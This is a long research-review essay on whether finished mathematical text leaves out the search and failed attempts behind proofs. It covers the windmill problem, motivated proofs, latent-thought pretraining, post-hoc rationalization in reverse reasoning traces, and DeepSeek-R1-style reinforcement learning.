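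Sanderson and Verma (2019), in *The unexpectedly hard windmill question (2011 IMO, Q2)*, suggest a more natural route. They try two, three and four points, notice that a line starting in the middle seems to stay there, and then define "middle" exactly by counting the points on each side. But they still ask why anyone would think of this, "given the vast space of possible things to consider".

The windmill problem was very hard. The IMO lists 563 contestants, of whom 22 got full marks on it and another five lost a single mark. 390 contestants scored 0 and 124 scored 1. According to a contestant's report in the UK IMO Register's *IMO 2011* (2011), that one point was a "charity mark" for proving something trivial. Xiang and colleagues incorrectly write in their paper that only a handful of more than 600 participants solved the problem.

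Only six contestants got perfect scores on Problem 6, and five of them failed to solve the windmill problem. Geoff Smith, who wrote the windmill problem, recalls in *The 2011 IMO in the Netherlands* (2011) that he tested it on a few trusted British experts and none of them solved it. He was amused to find it in a shortlist position that normally goes to easy or fairly easy problems.

### Seventy-four minutes of trying

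Unlike most problems, the windmill problem also has a public record of people searching for the solution. In *Minipolymath3 project*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2011) invited readers of a blog to solve it together, post partial ideas and avoid looking up the answer. The thread opened at 8:00 pm, and every comment is timestamped.

| Time | What a participant posted |
|---|---|
| 8:08 | Look at the outermost points, remove them, and work inwards layer by layer |
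| 8:26 | Treat the changes of pivot as a graph and look for a cycle |
| 8:27 | Some line always splits the points into two nearly equal sets |
| 8:28 | "That is surely true. How could this help us?" |
| 8:47 | The number of points on each side seems to stay constant |
| 9:14 | A solution that starts from the halving line |
| 9:19 | The same solution, from the person who asked the question at 8:28 and had missed the earlier post |

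The thread partly supports Xiang and colleagues, who guessed that most people would begin with the outermost points or with graphs. Participants tried both early on. The reply at 8:28 nearly makes their argument, since the halving line looked useless to someone who didn't yet know the rest of the solution.

But somebody did write that first step without the rest of the solution. It was the fourteenth numbered comment in the thread, and another 47 minutes passed before anyone turned it into a proof. Finding the step this way was unlikely but possible. A group that tries enough openings will probably find a good one, but will have more trouble recognizing it. This weakens the claim that a solver must know the full approach before starting, and suggests that a model needs some way to judge an opening after writing it.

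Xiang and colleagues also write that the internet has little to no discussion of how the usual approaches to this problem fail. The thread does contain some, with one participant objecting that the layer-by-layer approach is hard to follow because the line keeps jumping between layers, seemingly arbitrarily. However, this is only one thread, and the problem is unusually famous.

### Motivated proofs

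Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) complain in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that nearly all datasets for training and testing models on mathematics pair a question with an answer or a theorem with a proof. They don't show a mathematician looking for counterexamples, trying out a conjecture or searching the literature. Pretraining text does include blogs and question-and-answer sites, but Frieder and colleagues think it gives a weak signal because its quality is hard to control.

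They recommend collecting what George Pólya called motivated proofs, which make clear where each step comes from. Their first example is Cantor's theorem. Take any set X and a rule f that assigns a subset of X to each element of X. By the theorem, f misses at least one subset. For instance, let X = {1, 2, 3}, with f(1) = {1, 2}, f(2) = {3} and f(3) = {1, 3}.

The usual proof of Cantor's theorem shows that any function f from a set to its subsets misses at least one subset. It names one such subset, the set of all x that do not belong to f(x). If the original set is {1, 2, 3}, and f(1) contains 1, f(2) does not contain 2, and f(3) contains 3, then the missing subset is {2}. It differs from f(1) and f(3) because it contains neither 1 nor 3, and from f(2) because it contains 2. The proof is short and convincing, but it does not indicate how anyone thought of the set.

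The motivated version treats the missing subset as an unknown to solve for, the set of all x with some property P that is still to be found. For every y in X, this set must differ from f(y), so some element must be in one and not the other. The only element available is y itself, so the next step is to try y. Then P(y) must be true when y is not in f(y) and false when it is. This determines P and gives the same set as before.

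This is still a rational reconstruction. It moves from the goal to the answer without a wrong turn, and nobody claims that Cantor thought this way. The second example includes a small obstacle, but the author knew the way around it in advance. The claim is that 1 + x has an inverse whenever some power of x is zero. Trying a general polynomial as the inverse forces the coefficients to alternate between 1 and −1, but the last one also has to be 0, which is impossible. The attempt succeeds once it uses the fact that a high enough power of x is zero. If x³ = 0, for example, then (1 + x)(1 − x + x²) = 1 + x³ = 1.

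Frieder and colleagues asked two models of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2, to write motivated proofs of five results. They gave the models the definition, some examples, and one chance to fix an unmotivated step. The models often wrote what the researchers call pseudo-motivations. For Cantor's theorem, o1-preview introduced the question of whether x belongs to f(x), the step that needed explaining, with the words "an important question arises". Llama made two contradictory claims about x but still wrote the correct set, which looks like working backwards from a remembered answer. Both models did produce a motivated proof of one result in number theory, o1-preview on both tries and Llama on one.

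The researchers then tested whether the models could tell motivated proofs from unmotivated ones. Overall, o1-preview was right in 52 of 54 judgements and Llama in 33. Llama did worst on failed attempts that a model had written, accepting 12 of 15 as motivated, possibly because they were long and chatty. o1-preview could usually recognize a motivated proof but often couldn't write one. The results show that a model can easily pick up the style of an explanation without the content, which is a risk for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by adding more explanatory text. The test was small and both models are now old, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

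### What never reaches the page

Some of the missing material exists only in speech. Frieder and colleagues note that mathematicians pass on much of their advanced working knowledge in talks and conference conversations, which seldom end up in training data. At a more basic level, students learn how to work out a limit by doing many exercises, and no text spells out the routine. Recordings could capture some of this. Timothy Gowers, one of their co-authors, has posted videos of himself thinking aloud as he solves competition problems.

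In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says he has sometimes spent weeks proving a theorem and then written up only the last day's work. As an extreme way to capture what gets left out, he imagines giving every mathematician a camera to record every conversation and everything they write, including the ideas that fail, and training a model on all of it. He suspects that even this wouldn't be enough, because most breakthroughs happen in people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain how they had them. He suggests that machines instead learn as graduate students do, from endless failure.

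If Fortnow is right, the data is even poorer than Xiang and colleagues suppose, and collecting more of it is less likely to help, because some of the z's were never in words. Fortnow offers this as a hunch based on experience. He also wrote that AI had contributed only modestly to finding new theorems, which stopped being true within a year. The omissions in finished text did not prevent the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026, which Hadari and Koberda discuss.

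### Six failed routes and a seventh

Research takes weeks or years, compared with hours for contest problems. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a long project that used publicly available models to study a number whose exact value has been an open question since 1953.

The Grothendieck constant measures how far an easier version of a hard problem can overestimate the answer. The original problem is to assign a sign, +1 or −1, to every row and column of a table of numbers, multiply each entry by the signs of its row and column, and make the sum of the results as large as possible. This is hard for large tables. It becomes much easier if each row and column gets a vector of length 1 instead of a sign, but then the total may be too large. For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best signs give 2 and the best vectors give 2√2,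 about 1.41 times as much. The constant is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds, whatever the table.

When the project began, the best published bounds put the constant between 1.6769 and 1.7822. Li and colleagues raised the lower bound to 6π/11, or about 1.7135, and reduced the upper bound to 1.7818. The new upper bound came from earlier conversations with GPT-5.5-Pro. The lower bound came from a system that combined a reasoning model with a coding agent. The system used session reports as its memory, and the researchers steered it with a file of instructions. It ran for about 240 sessions in June and July 2026.

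At first the system looked for a still better upper bound. Such bounds come from recipes for turning the vectors back into signs. A recipe with score γ gives an upper bound of π/(2γ) on the constant, so a higher score is better. The classical recipe scores 0.8814, and the system reached about 0.882. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ways to raise the score further, but all of them failed because cancelling an unwanted cubic term also weakened the useful linear term. The system recorded each failure and then began a seventh variation.

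In session 18 the researchers told the system to stop looking for a better recipe and try to prove that no recipe could score much higher. A theorem by Assaf Naor and Oded Regev turns any upper bound Γ on the scores into a lower bound of π/(2Γ). The researchers' instruction contained no new mathematics, because the original problem statement had already suggested this route.

The system later spent fourteen sessions on partial results that didn't yield a general proof, and the researchers redirected it again. It then found a type of constraint that still holds when recipes are mixed, and proved an upper bound of 11/12. This bound gives π/(2 × 11/12) = 6π/11. The first complete write-up came about a day after the key idea.

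Li and colleagues conclude that the system was very good at carrying out a plan and much less reliable at choosing one. They gave it about forty directives during the project. Some changed the project's direction, and others set priorities, such as preferring a general result to a sharper but narrower one.

The system also lost track of earlier results. In session 4 it built a fast numerical test, with a warning that the scores were safe only for exploration. Later summaries omitted the warning, and by session 44 an unreliable score had become the record upper bound. In session 8 the system had proved a criterion that would have exposed the mistake, but it lost the criterion and had to prove it again before the record was withdrawn, 25 days after it was set. The full archive still contained both the warning and the criterion, but each new session worked from a much shorter summary, which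 the system rewrote about two hundred times.

### Is the training data to blame?

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the training data explains this pattern. Papers and textbooks contain many examples of how to carry out an argument but rarely show anyone deciding to abandon one. Li and colleagues offer the same explanation for the lost warnings. Finished papers state results without the earlier doubts, so a model that keeps rewriting a summary may gradually make it read like a paper.

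Another proposed explanation is the way models are rewarded in training. Developers can automatically score an answer or a formal proof, so models get plenty of feedback on execution. The choice of a research direction may not produce results for weeks, and its value is hard to measure. A model trained this way could be bad at choosing directions even if every paper came with its author's notebooks. The case study can't separate the two explanations, because the same models learned from both the text and the rewards.

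Limited context may be enough to explain the lost warnings. The project produced more mathematics than a model can read at once, so each summary had to leave something out. Li and colleagues cite research showing that people also lose this kind of detail when they retell things, and in people the loss isn't caused by reading mathematics papers. Limited context explains the seventh attempt less well, because the system had noted that its failures had a common cause and still carried on. It may have been sticking to its goal, as people often do. The project had no human team working from the same notes for comparison.

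When the researchers told the system to step back and look for a common pattern, it often did this well, but it could not judge when to do so. This fits a narrow form of the data hypothesis, since finished proofs rarely show when to give up on an approach, but it fits the reward explanation equally well.

Li and colleagues also report that an unreleased OpenAI model found the core of solutions to ten open problems without human help that summer. If that model learned from much the same papers, then either the rest of its training made up for what those papers leave out, or the omission matters less than the hypothesis suggests. A direct test would be to train two models with identical rewards, but only one on records of search, and compare how soon each drops a failing approach.

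## The view that search can be inferred from finished text

The printed line 8051 = 83 × 97 doesn't show that the factors came from a difference of two squares, 90² − 7², but a reader who knows some algebra can work that out. Ruan and colleagues think models can make similar inferences. They point out that people learn from a research paper partly by reconstructing the author's thinking as they read. A model that did this could learn steps that no document states.

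### Why prediction favours filling the gaps

Ordinary pretraining already pushes models a little toward inferring the search behind a finished text. Suppose a model must predict what follows "8051 =". If it can predict only that a two-digit number is likely, it has to spread its probability over ninety candidates. If it has internally computed that 8051 is 90² − 7², it can put nearly all of that probability on 83 and 97. Training therefore favours any internal computation that makes the 83 easier to predict, even if the text doesn't describe that computation.

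Xiang and colleagues argue that the difficulty is the limited computation a model can do before each token. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this limit by letting a model write short thoughts while it reads. They had Mistral 7B, an open model, generate several thoughts after every token of a web page without seeing the rest of the page. They rewarded a thought if it made the real continuation more likely than the average thought at that point did.

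After this training on mathematical web pages, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense, though it had not trained on either test. The thoughts hardly improved its predictions of the average token. They helped mostly with difficult tokens, such as the name of the theorem a proof will use or the start of a new step. Finished text tends to leave out the reasons for these choices. Zelikman and colleagues also note that a perfect predictor of text would gain nothing from such thoughts, which help because real models are limited.

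### Training on guessed thoughts

Ruan and colleagues go further and add the missing thoughts to the training text. They call a passage of finished text X and the latent thoughts behind it Z. Their method has five steps:

1. Cut each web page into chunks of about eight sentences. Each chunk is an X.
2. Show a model the chunk and the three chunks before it, and ask for the missing background knowledge and reasoning. Its reply is Z.
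3. Toss a coin. On heads, put Z before X, so that the model in training learns to think first and then write. On tails, put Z after X, so that it learns to guess the thoughts from the text.
4. Train on the result by ordinary next-token prediction, with markers that show where the thoughts begin and end and which order applies.
5. At test time, have the trained model reason between the same markers before it answers.

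A single model learns the joint probability p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z) from the first order, and learns to guess Z from X, with probability q(Z | X), from the second.

The model in training was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. The researchers limited it to 480 million tokens of mathematical web text but let it process 8 billion tokens in total, so it could reread the pages or train on material derived from them. They compared several ways of spending that budget:

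| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages throughout, exempt from the limit | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The same pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The rise from 5.7% to 25.4% overstates how much TinyLlama learned from the pages, because it was partly learning mathematics from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a far stronger model that wrote the thoughts. The 19.4% is a fairer comparison, since GPT-4o-mini also wrote those paraphrases and added detailed reasoning to them. The remaining six points seem to come from keeping each thought separate from the text and next to the passage it explains. When the researchers treated the thoughts as ordinary text and mixed them with unrelated chunks, the model scored 22.4% on MATH and only 20.2% on GSM8K.

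A later experiment suggests that the method also works outside mathematics. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) inserted thoughts into general web pages, trained a small model on them, and measured how well it predicted other, unaltered pages. A model trained without additions would have needed 1.80 times as much real text to match one trained with 32 thoughts per page, and 1.48 times as much to match one trained with 32 paraphrases per page. Joining the paraphrases of each page into one long document raised the second figure to 1.64, so half of the advantage of thoughts over paraphrases may have little to do with thinking. A stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, again wrote the thoughts.

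### When the model writes its own thoughts

To reduce the dependence on a stronger model, Ruan and colleagues used expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for data with a hidden part. It alternates between guessing the hidden part with the current model and refitting the model to the guesses. In each round, the model proposed four candidate thoughts for every chunk and gave each a weight:

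w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

The procedure then picked one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and the researchers trained the next model on the chosen thoughts.

The factoring line can serve as X, with made-up probabilities. The thought "this is 90² − 7²" has a probability of 0.01 before the model sees the line, makes the line 90% likely, and has a probability of 0.1 as a guess afterwards. Its weight is 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.09. The thought "83 looks promising" also makes the line 90% likely, but it is less likely beforehand (0.001) and more likely as a guess afterwards (0.3), so its weight is 0.003. The procedure is therefore thirty times as likely to pick the first thought as the second. In principle, it is more likely to pick thoughts that someone could have had before knowing the result.

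This protection is weaker in practice because the same model supplies p(Z). That model learned what thoughts look like from a warm-up set that GPT-4o-mini wrote with access to the finished text. If those thoughts used hindsight, the model will assign high probability to other thoughts that do. Having only four candidates to choose from also limits the protection.

The warm-up covered 240 million tokens of text. TinyLlama then generated thoughts for 1.92 billion tokens of other pages. The researchers retrained it from the same starting point in every round, so that only the thoughts changed. Its accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, but the gains continued into a fourth round when the model was fine-tuned on MATH's training problems. It also beat models trained only on the raw pages, including one that used as much computation. On GSM8K, its accuracy with a few worked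 examples in the prompt fell from round to round but stayed above that of the raw-text models.

These rounds are better evidence for the view than the 25.4% result, even though the improvements are smaller, because the model learned from its own guesses. They don't show that the model could have started without GPT-4o-mini. The experiments also used one small model and mostly mathematical text, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge.

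### Plans that the training text never states

A model can also learn unwritten steps without writing any thoughts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. Each problem lists, in shuffled order, how some quantities depend on others, and the task is to find one of them. Without its story, a very short problem might be to find Y given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2.

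The training solutions compute only what the answer requires. Here they would compute X, then Y, and leave out E. A person would probably find this solution by working backwards, noticing that Y depends on X and that nothing depends on E, but the solutions don't include that reasoning.

The model solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, almost always without unnecessary steps. It also did well on problems that needed up to 32 operations, although its training examples had no more than 21. The harder training set had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, far too many for a model of that size to memorize.

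Ye and colleagues then looked for the plan inside the model using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's internal state. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe could identify which quantities the solution would need with over 99% accuracy on problems of familiar length. Probes on an untrained model did much worse, so the information came from training. Another probe showed that the model had computed which quantities depended on which before the question appeared, including quantities that the solution would not need.

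The probes also helped explain mistakes. When the model computed an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually marked it as necessary beforehand. This suggests that the model uses the plan, though the researchers did not alter the plan to see whether the solution would change.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model with plenty of data can learn to plan backwards even if its training text only runs forwards. This is a direct counterexample to any claim that a model must see a skill written out to learn it. But their problems involve little search, meaning trying and rejecting approaches. Computing an unnecessary quantity such as E only wastes a step, and anyone can find the necessary quantities mechanically by tracing back from the question, whereas no such procedure exists for the windmill problem.

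Ye and colleagues also found that a 16-layer network solved harder problems than a 4-layer network twice its size. This supports Xiang and colleagues' point that a model can do only a limited amount of thinking without writing it down. Ye and colleagues decline to apply their findings directly to models like GPT-4 or to harder mathematics.

### Procedures and chains of steps

Evidence about models trained on real text is less direct. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied which documents influenced particular answers from two Cohere models. They used influence functions, which estimate how much more likely an answer would have become if a given document had been given more weight in training. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning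 questions.

For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. A document that influenced one calculation of a line's slope usually influenced the others, even though the numbers differed. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

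So the models had apparently learned a method from finished examples rather than looking up answers. Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the pretraining text, and they acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained many of the intermediate results, such as 7 − 4 = 3, and these had little influence. A bigger limitation here is that the slope documents state the formula outright, and applying a written procedure to new numbers is easier than inferring an unwritten one.

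Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain how a model might infer more than any single document contains. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can combine two facts it has learned well.

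Suppose A affects C only through B. If B has a probability of 0.9 when A is true, and C has a probability of 0.8 when B is true and 0.1 when B is false, then the probability of C given A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Someone who had never seen A and C together could still calculate this from the two links. For such chains, Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the intermediate steps gives a less biased estimate than a direct guess. Their proof assumes that the training data contain only neighbouring pairs and that training pulls every estimate somewhat towards equal probabilities for all possible values.

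They also trained small models on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, where each example showed only a few variables and certain pairs never appeared together. Writing down intermediate variables helped the models with the missing pairs, even when the models chose those variables themselves. It didn't help when the examples grouped largely unrelated variables or showed nearly all the variables at once.

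Finished proofs and worked solutions plausibly have the right structure for a model to learn to produce chains of reasoning that nobody had written, since each contains a few closely connected steps and the same steps recur in different combinations. But in the artificial worlds that Prystawski and colleagues studied, a model could pass through irrelevant variables until it reached the target and lose little accuracy. A mathematician who picks moves this way may never finish. Prystawski and colleagues explain how a model can join familiar steps, but not how it would learn to abandon a bad one.

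### Thoughts written with the answer in view

The main objection to inferring the thoughts behind a finished text is that whoever infers them has already seen the conclusion. A model that has seen "8051 = 83 × 97" can write a smooth account of how to find the factor 83, but the account would be a post-hoc rationalization and may not help someone who has seen only 8051.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied the general practice of asking a model for a trace that connects a question to a known answer. Another model, the student, then trains on these traces. The trouble is that the traces come from the distribution P(R | Q, A), where R is the reasoning, Q the question and A the answer, while the student will have to reason from Q alone. The researchers measured the answer's effect on a trace in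 three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace, leaving out words from the question and giving rarer words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in a model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is the share of a model's surprise at the answer that disappears once it has read the trace. If the surprise falls from 2 bits per token to 1, the score is 0.5.

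The last measure needs careful interpretation, because a sound derivation should also make its answer less surprising. For a mathematical problem, a perfect score might only mean that the trace reached the answer. The measure makes more sense for the open-ended chat requests that Peng and colleagues used, where the answer is a whole written response.

They tried telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and also a method of their own. In their method, the model first writes a skeleton of labelled steps, such as planning, inference and backtracking, with short descriptions that leave out specific results ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the full trace from the skeleton. The scores below are on a common scale, and lower means less dependence on the answer:

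| Instruction to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Traces with low trajectory and probabilistic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to hide the answer made the wording slightly less revealing but tied the trace more closely to the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear when they try not to, but they did not test whether anything similar happens inside the model. The skeleton lowered all three scores, although the model could see the answer throughout.

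Training on ordinary backward traces lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 70.0 to 33.3. The score fell to 40.0 with skeleton traces and to 44.2 with traces from a model specially trained to write skeletons. Rationalization does not explain all of the decline, because the training requests contained little competition mathematics. On a test of open-ended requests, training on skeleton traces led to a higher score (48.2) than training on traces written without the answer (45.2), so knowing the answer can evidently help whoever writes the trace.

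Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They had a reasoning model solve mathematics problems with and without a correct solution in view, and counted words that suggest doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". Without help, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem, including 182.5 such words. When it could see a full solution, including the long thinking that led to it, it wrote 1,873 tokens, including 8.8 such words. The researchers then trained the model on 800 responses, either all unaided or all aided. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. Every training response was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the difference.

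In another condition, the model saw only the polished solution without the thinking, which is the closest case to inferring thoughts from finished text. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.78. It still wrote about 12,000 tokens with 159.8 words of doubt, so seeing a finished solution did not make most of its reasoning short and confident. But even in this milder version, training a model to match predictions made with a polished solution in view somewhat lowered its accuracy on new problems.

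Another approach, used in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), has a model revise and repair the student's own attempts with the help of the answer. A comparison with traces written from scratch suggests that starting from the student's draft matters most. The revised traces at least begin with reasoning the student might produce itself.

### A plausible route and the author's route

Someone could find the factor 83 by writing 8051 as a difference of two squares, or by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn and failing 22 times first. The printed line is the same either way. For training, it may not matter which method the author used, as long as the inferred method works from the question alone and carries over to other numbers. But a claim about how the author found 83 is true only if it describes the method the author used.

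Ruan and colleagues mostly need the weaker claim. They call the inferred thoughts "plausible", treat GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a proxy for human ones, and judge the thoughts by how well models trained on them perform. Better scores can't show how the author reached a result. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) points out a similar problem that arises even without a human author, which is that a model with a hidden variable for its strategy can reproduce the observed answers perfectly while ignoring the variable. Ruan and colleagues do have evidence that their model uses its thoughts, since its MATH score fell from 25.4% to 20.3% when they made it reason in ordinary text instead of between the markers. But this is not evidence of how the people who wrote the web pages reasoned.

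The inferred thoughts also tend to be tidy. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to provide background knowledge and derivations, and it mostly wrote clean explanations, such as why a statistical method requires centred data. These are rational reconstructions with more of the justification filled in. Training does little to encourage dead ends, because a failed attempt rarely makes the printed text easier to predict. The skeletons of Peng and colleagues include a label for backtracking, but a wrong turn planned by a writer who knows the answer is staged, like the rough work in some textbooks.

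The public thread on the windmill problem could be used to check this view on a small scale. Researchers could give only the official solution to a model that had never read the thread, and ask it for the thinking behind the solution. The model would probably come up with the halving line and a good reason to try it. It would be harder for it to also propose peeling off the outermost points or drawing a graph of the pivots, which the participants tried first and abandoned.

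## The view that models learn to search from trial and reward

Training a model to factor numbers doesn't require working out how someone found the 83 in "8051 = 83 × 97". A program can check any factors the model proposes, and training can reinforce whatever led to the correct ones. The text only has to supply problems with checkable answers. The model writes its own attempts, including wrong turns, and may develop ways of searching that no human wrote down.

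DeepSeek takes this view, though it agrees with Xiang and colleagues about what human text lacks. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, human-written answers often omit reflection and verification, so training a model to imitate them may hold it back. The company also expected that a model trained to copy human reasoning would struggle to surpass it. Xiang and colleagues concluded that developers should train models on the missing search, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero through trial and reward, without demonstrations.

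### One training step

In the number game Countdown, players combine a few given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of 25, 30, 3 and 4 with a target of 32. Suppose the rules require every number exactly once, and a model makes five attempts:

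| What the model writes | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 | 32, but 30 is unused | 0 | −0.5 |
| 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 | 43 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 30 × 4 is too big. 32 is 8 × 4, so make 8 from the rest: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 | 32 | 1 | +2 |
| 30 − 25 + 3 × 4 | 17 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 | 23 | 0 | −0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives the advantages in the last column. The successful attempt worked backward from the target, while the others combined numbers without a plan for reaching it.

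To see what the update does, treat this as a single choice, and suppose the model worked backward with probability 0.2 before the step. The update changes the log-odds of working backward (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). An attempt that worked backward contributes its advantage times 1 − 0.2, and any other attempt contributes its advantage times 0 − 0.2. The average is

(2 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.5) × (−0.2)) / 5 = 0.4

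With a learning rate of 1, the odds of working backward rise from 0.25 to about 0.37, and the probability from 20% to about 27%, even though nobody told the model that working backward was a good idea.

A real attempt involves thousands of such choices, one per token, and training adjusts them all by much smaller amounts. DeepSeek's version also limits how far one update can push the model and penalizes it for drifting from a reference copy. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

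If all attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already answer correctly some of the time.

### What R1-Zero learned

At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each. By the end it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. This was well above the average human competitor's score. Its responses grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches.

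DeepSeek published one example from partway through training, in which the model has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, reaches an equation containing x⁴, then breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts again. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", but the published part of the restart begins by squaring both sides, as before, so it is better evidence of a habit of rechecking than of a new idea.

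An early version of R1, trained on DeepSeek's readable examples of reasoning, scored 59.0% on the AIME. That rose to 74.0% after reinforcement learning, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. On the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, R1-Zero still scored higher than R1, 88.1% to 78.8%. These figures fit DeepSeek's suspicion about demonstrations only loosely, because the company attributes the low early score to the small number of examples, and 59.0% is still far above the 15.6% that R1-Zero started from.

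The results changed the direction of the field, and a large share of later research has tried to extend the method or explain why it works. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential".

One extension needs no program to check answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary pairs of questions and answers. The model writes a trace from the question alone, and training rewards the trace if it makes the known answer more probable. For example, without any reasoning the model might give one word of the answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.05, and a trace might raise these to 0.95 and 0.5. One version of the reward divides each new probability by the old one, so the easy word contributes about 1.06 and the hard word 10. A plain average of the probabilities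 is riskier, because easy words can dominate it and the model can then earn a high reward with trivial or empty traces.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 such pairs. These models outperformed models fine-tuned on the same pairs in the usual way, especially on complex reasoning. This shows that trial and reward can work on finished text too. The model writes its trace without seeing the answer used to score it, which avoids the hindsight that Peng and colleagues measured.

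### What the base model already had

R1-Zero did not learn everything from reward, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include model-written text, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also says the training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, which let the base model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. This is a weaker claim than saying that a model learned to search from reward alone.

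Gandhi and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters. They trained two small base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown for 250 steps with the same rewards. Both played poorly at first. Qwen began to write longer and more accurate responses around step 30 and ended at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached about 30%.

The researchers looked for four behaviours in what the models wrote:

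- verification, or checking a result, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high"
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed
- subgoal setting, such as deciding to make 8 first
- backward chaining, or reasoning from the target to the given numbers

Qwen showed all four behaviors before any reward training, and far more often than Llama did. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed them more often than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

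This comparison alone can't show that the behaviours made the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama a small amount of extra training, which they call priming, before the reward training and left everything else the same. They primed it on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in a separate experiment, on mathematical web pages.

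| Llama's preparation | Countdown result after reward training |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or filler of the same length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions that show the behaviours | As good as Qwen, or better |
| The same behaviours, but every answer wrong | The same as with correct answers |
| Web pages rich in the behaviours | About as good as Qwen |
| Web pages with few of them | Limited improvement |

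The result with wrong answers is the most surprising, because Llama could not have learned correct solutions from those examples. It could still learn the habit of checking and starting over, which was enough of a starting point because the rewards then favoured attempts in which checking and backtracking led to the right answer. When the examples included all four behaviours, training with rewards strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

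Gandhi and colleagues had a model classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages to see how common the behaviours are in ordinary text. Backtracking and verification were infrequent, even though both collections were meant for training models in mathematics. This supports Xiang and colleagues' claim about what the text lacks. But the web-page experiment also shows that the material exists and that a little of it can help, since the enriched set had only 8.3 million tokens.

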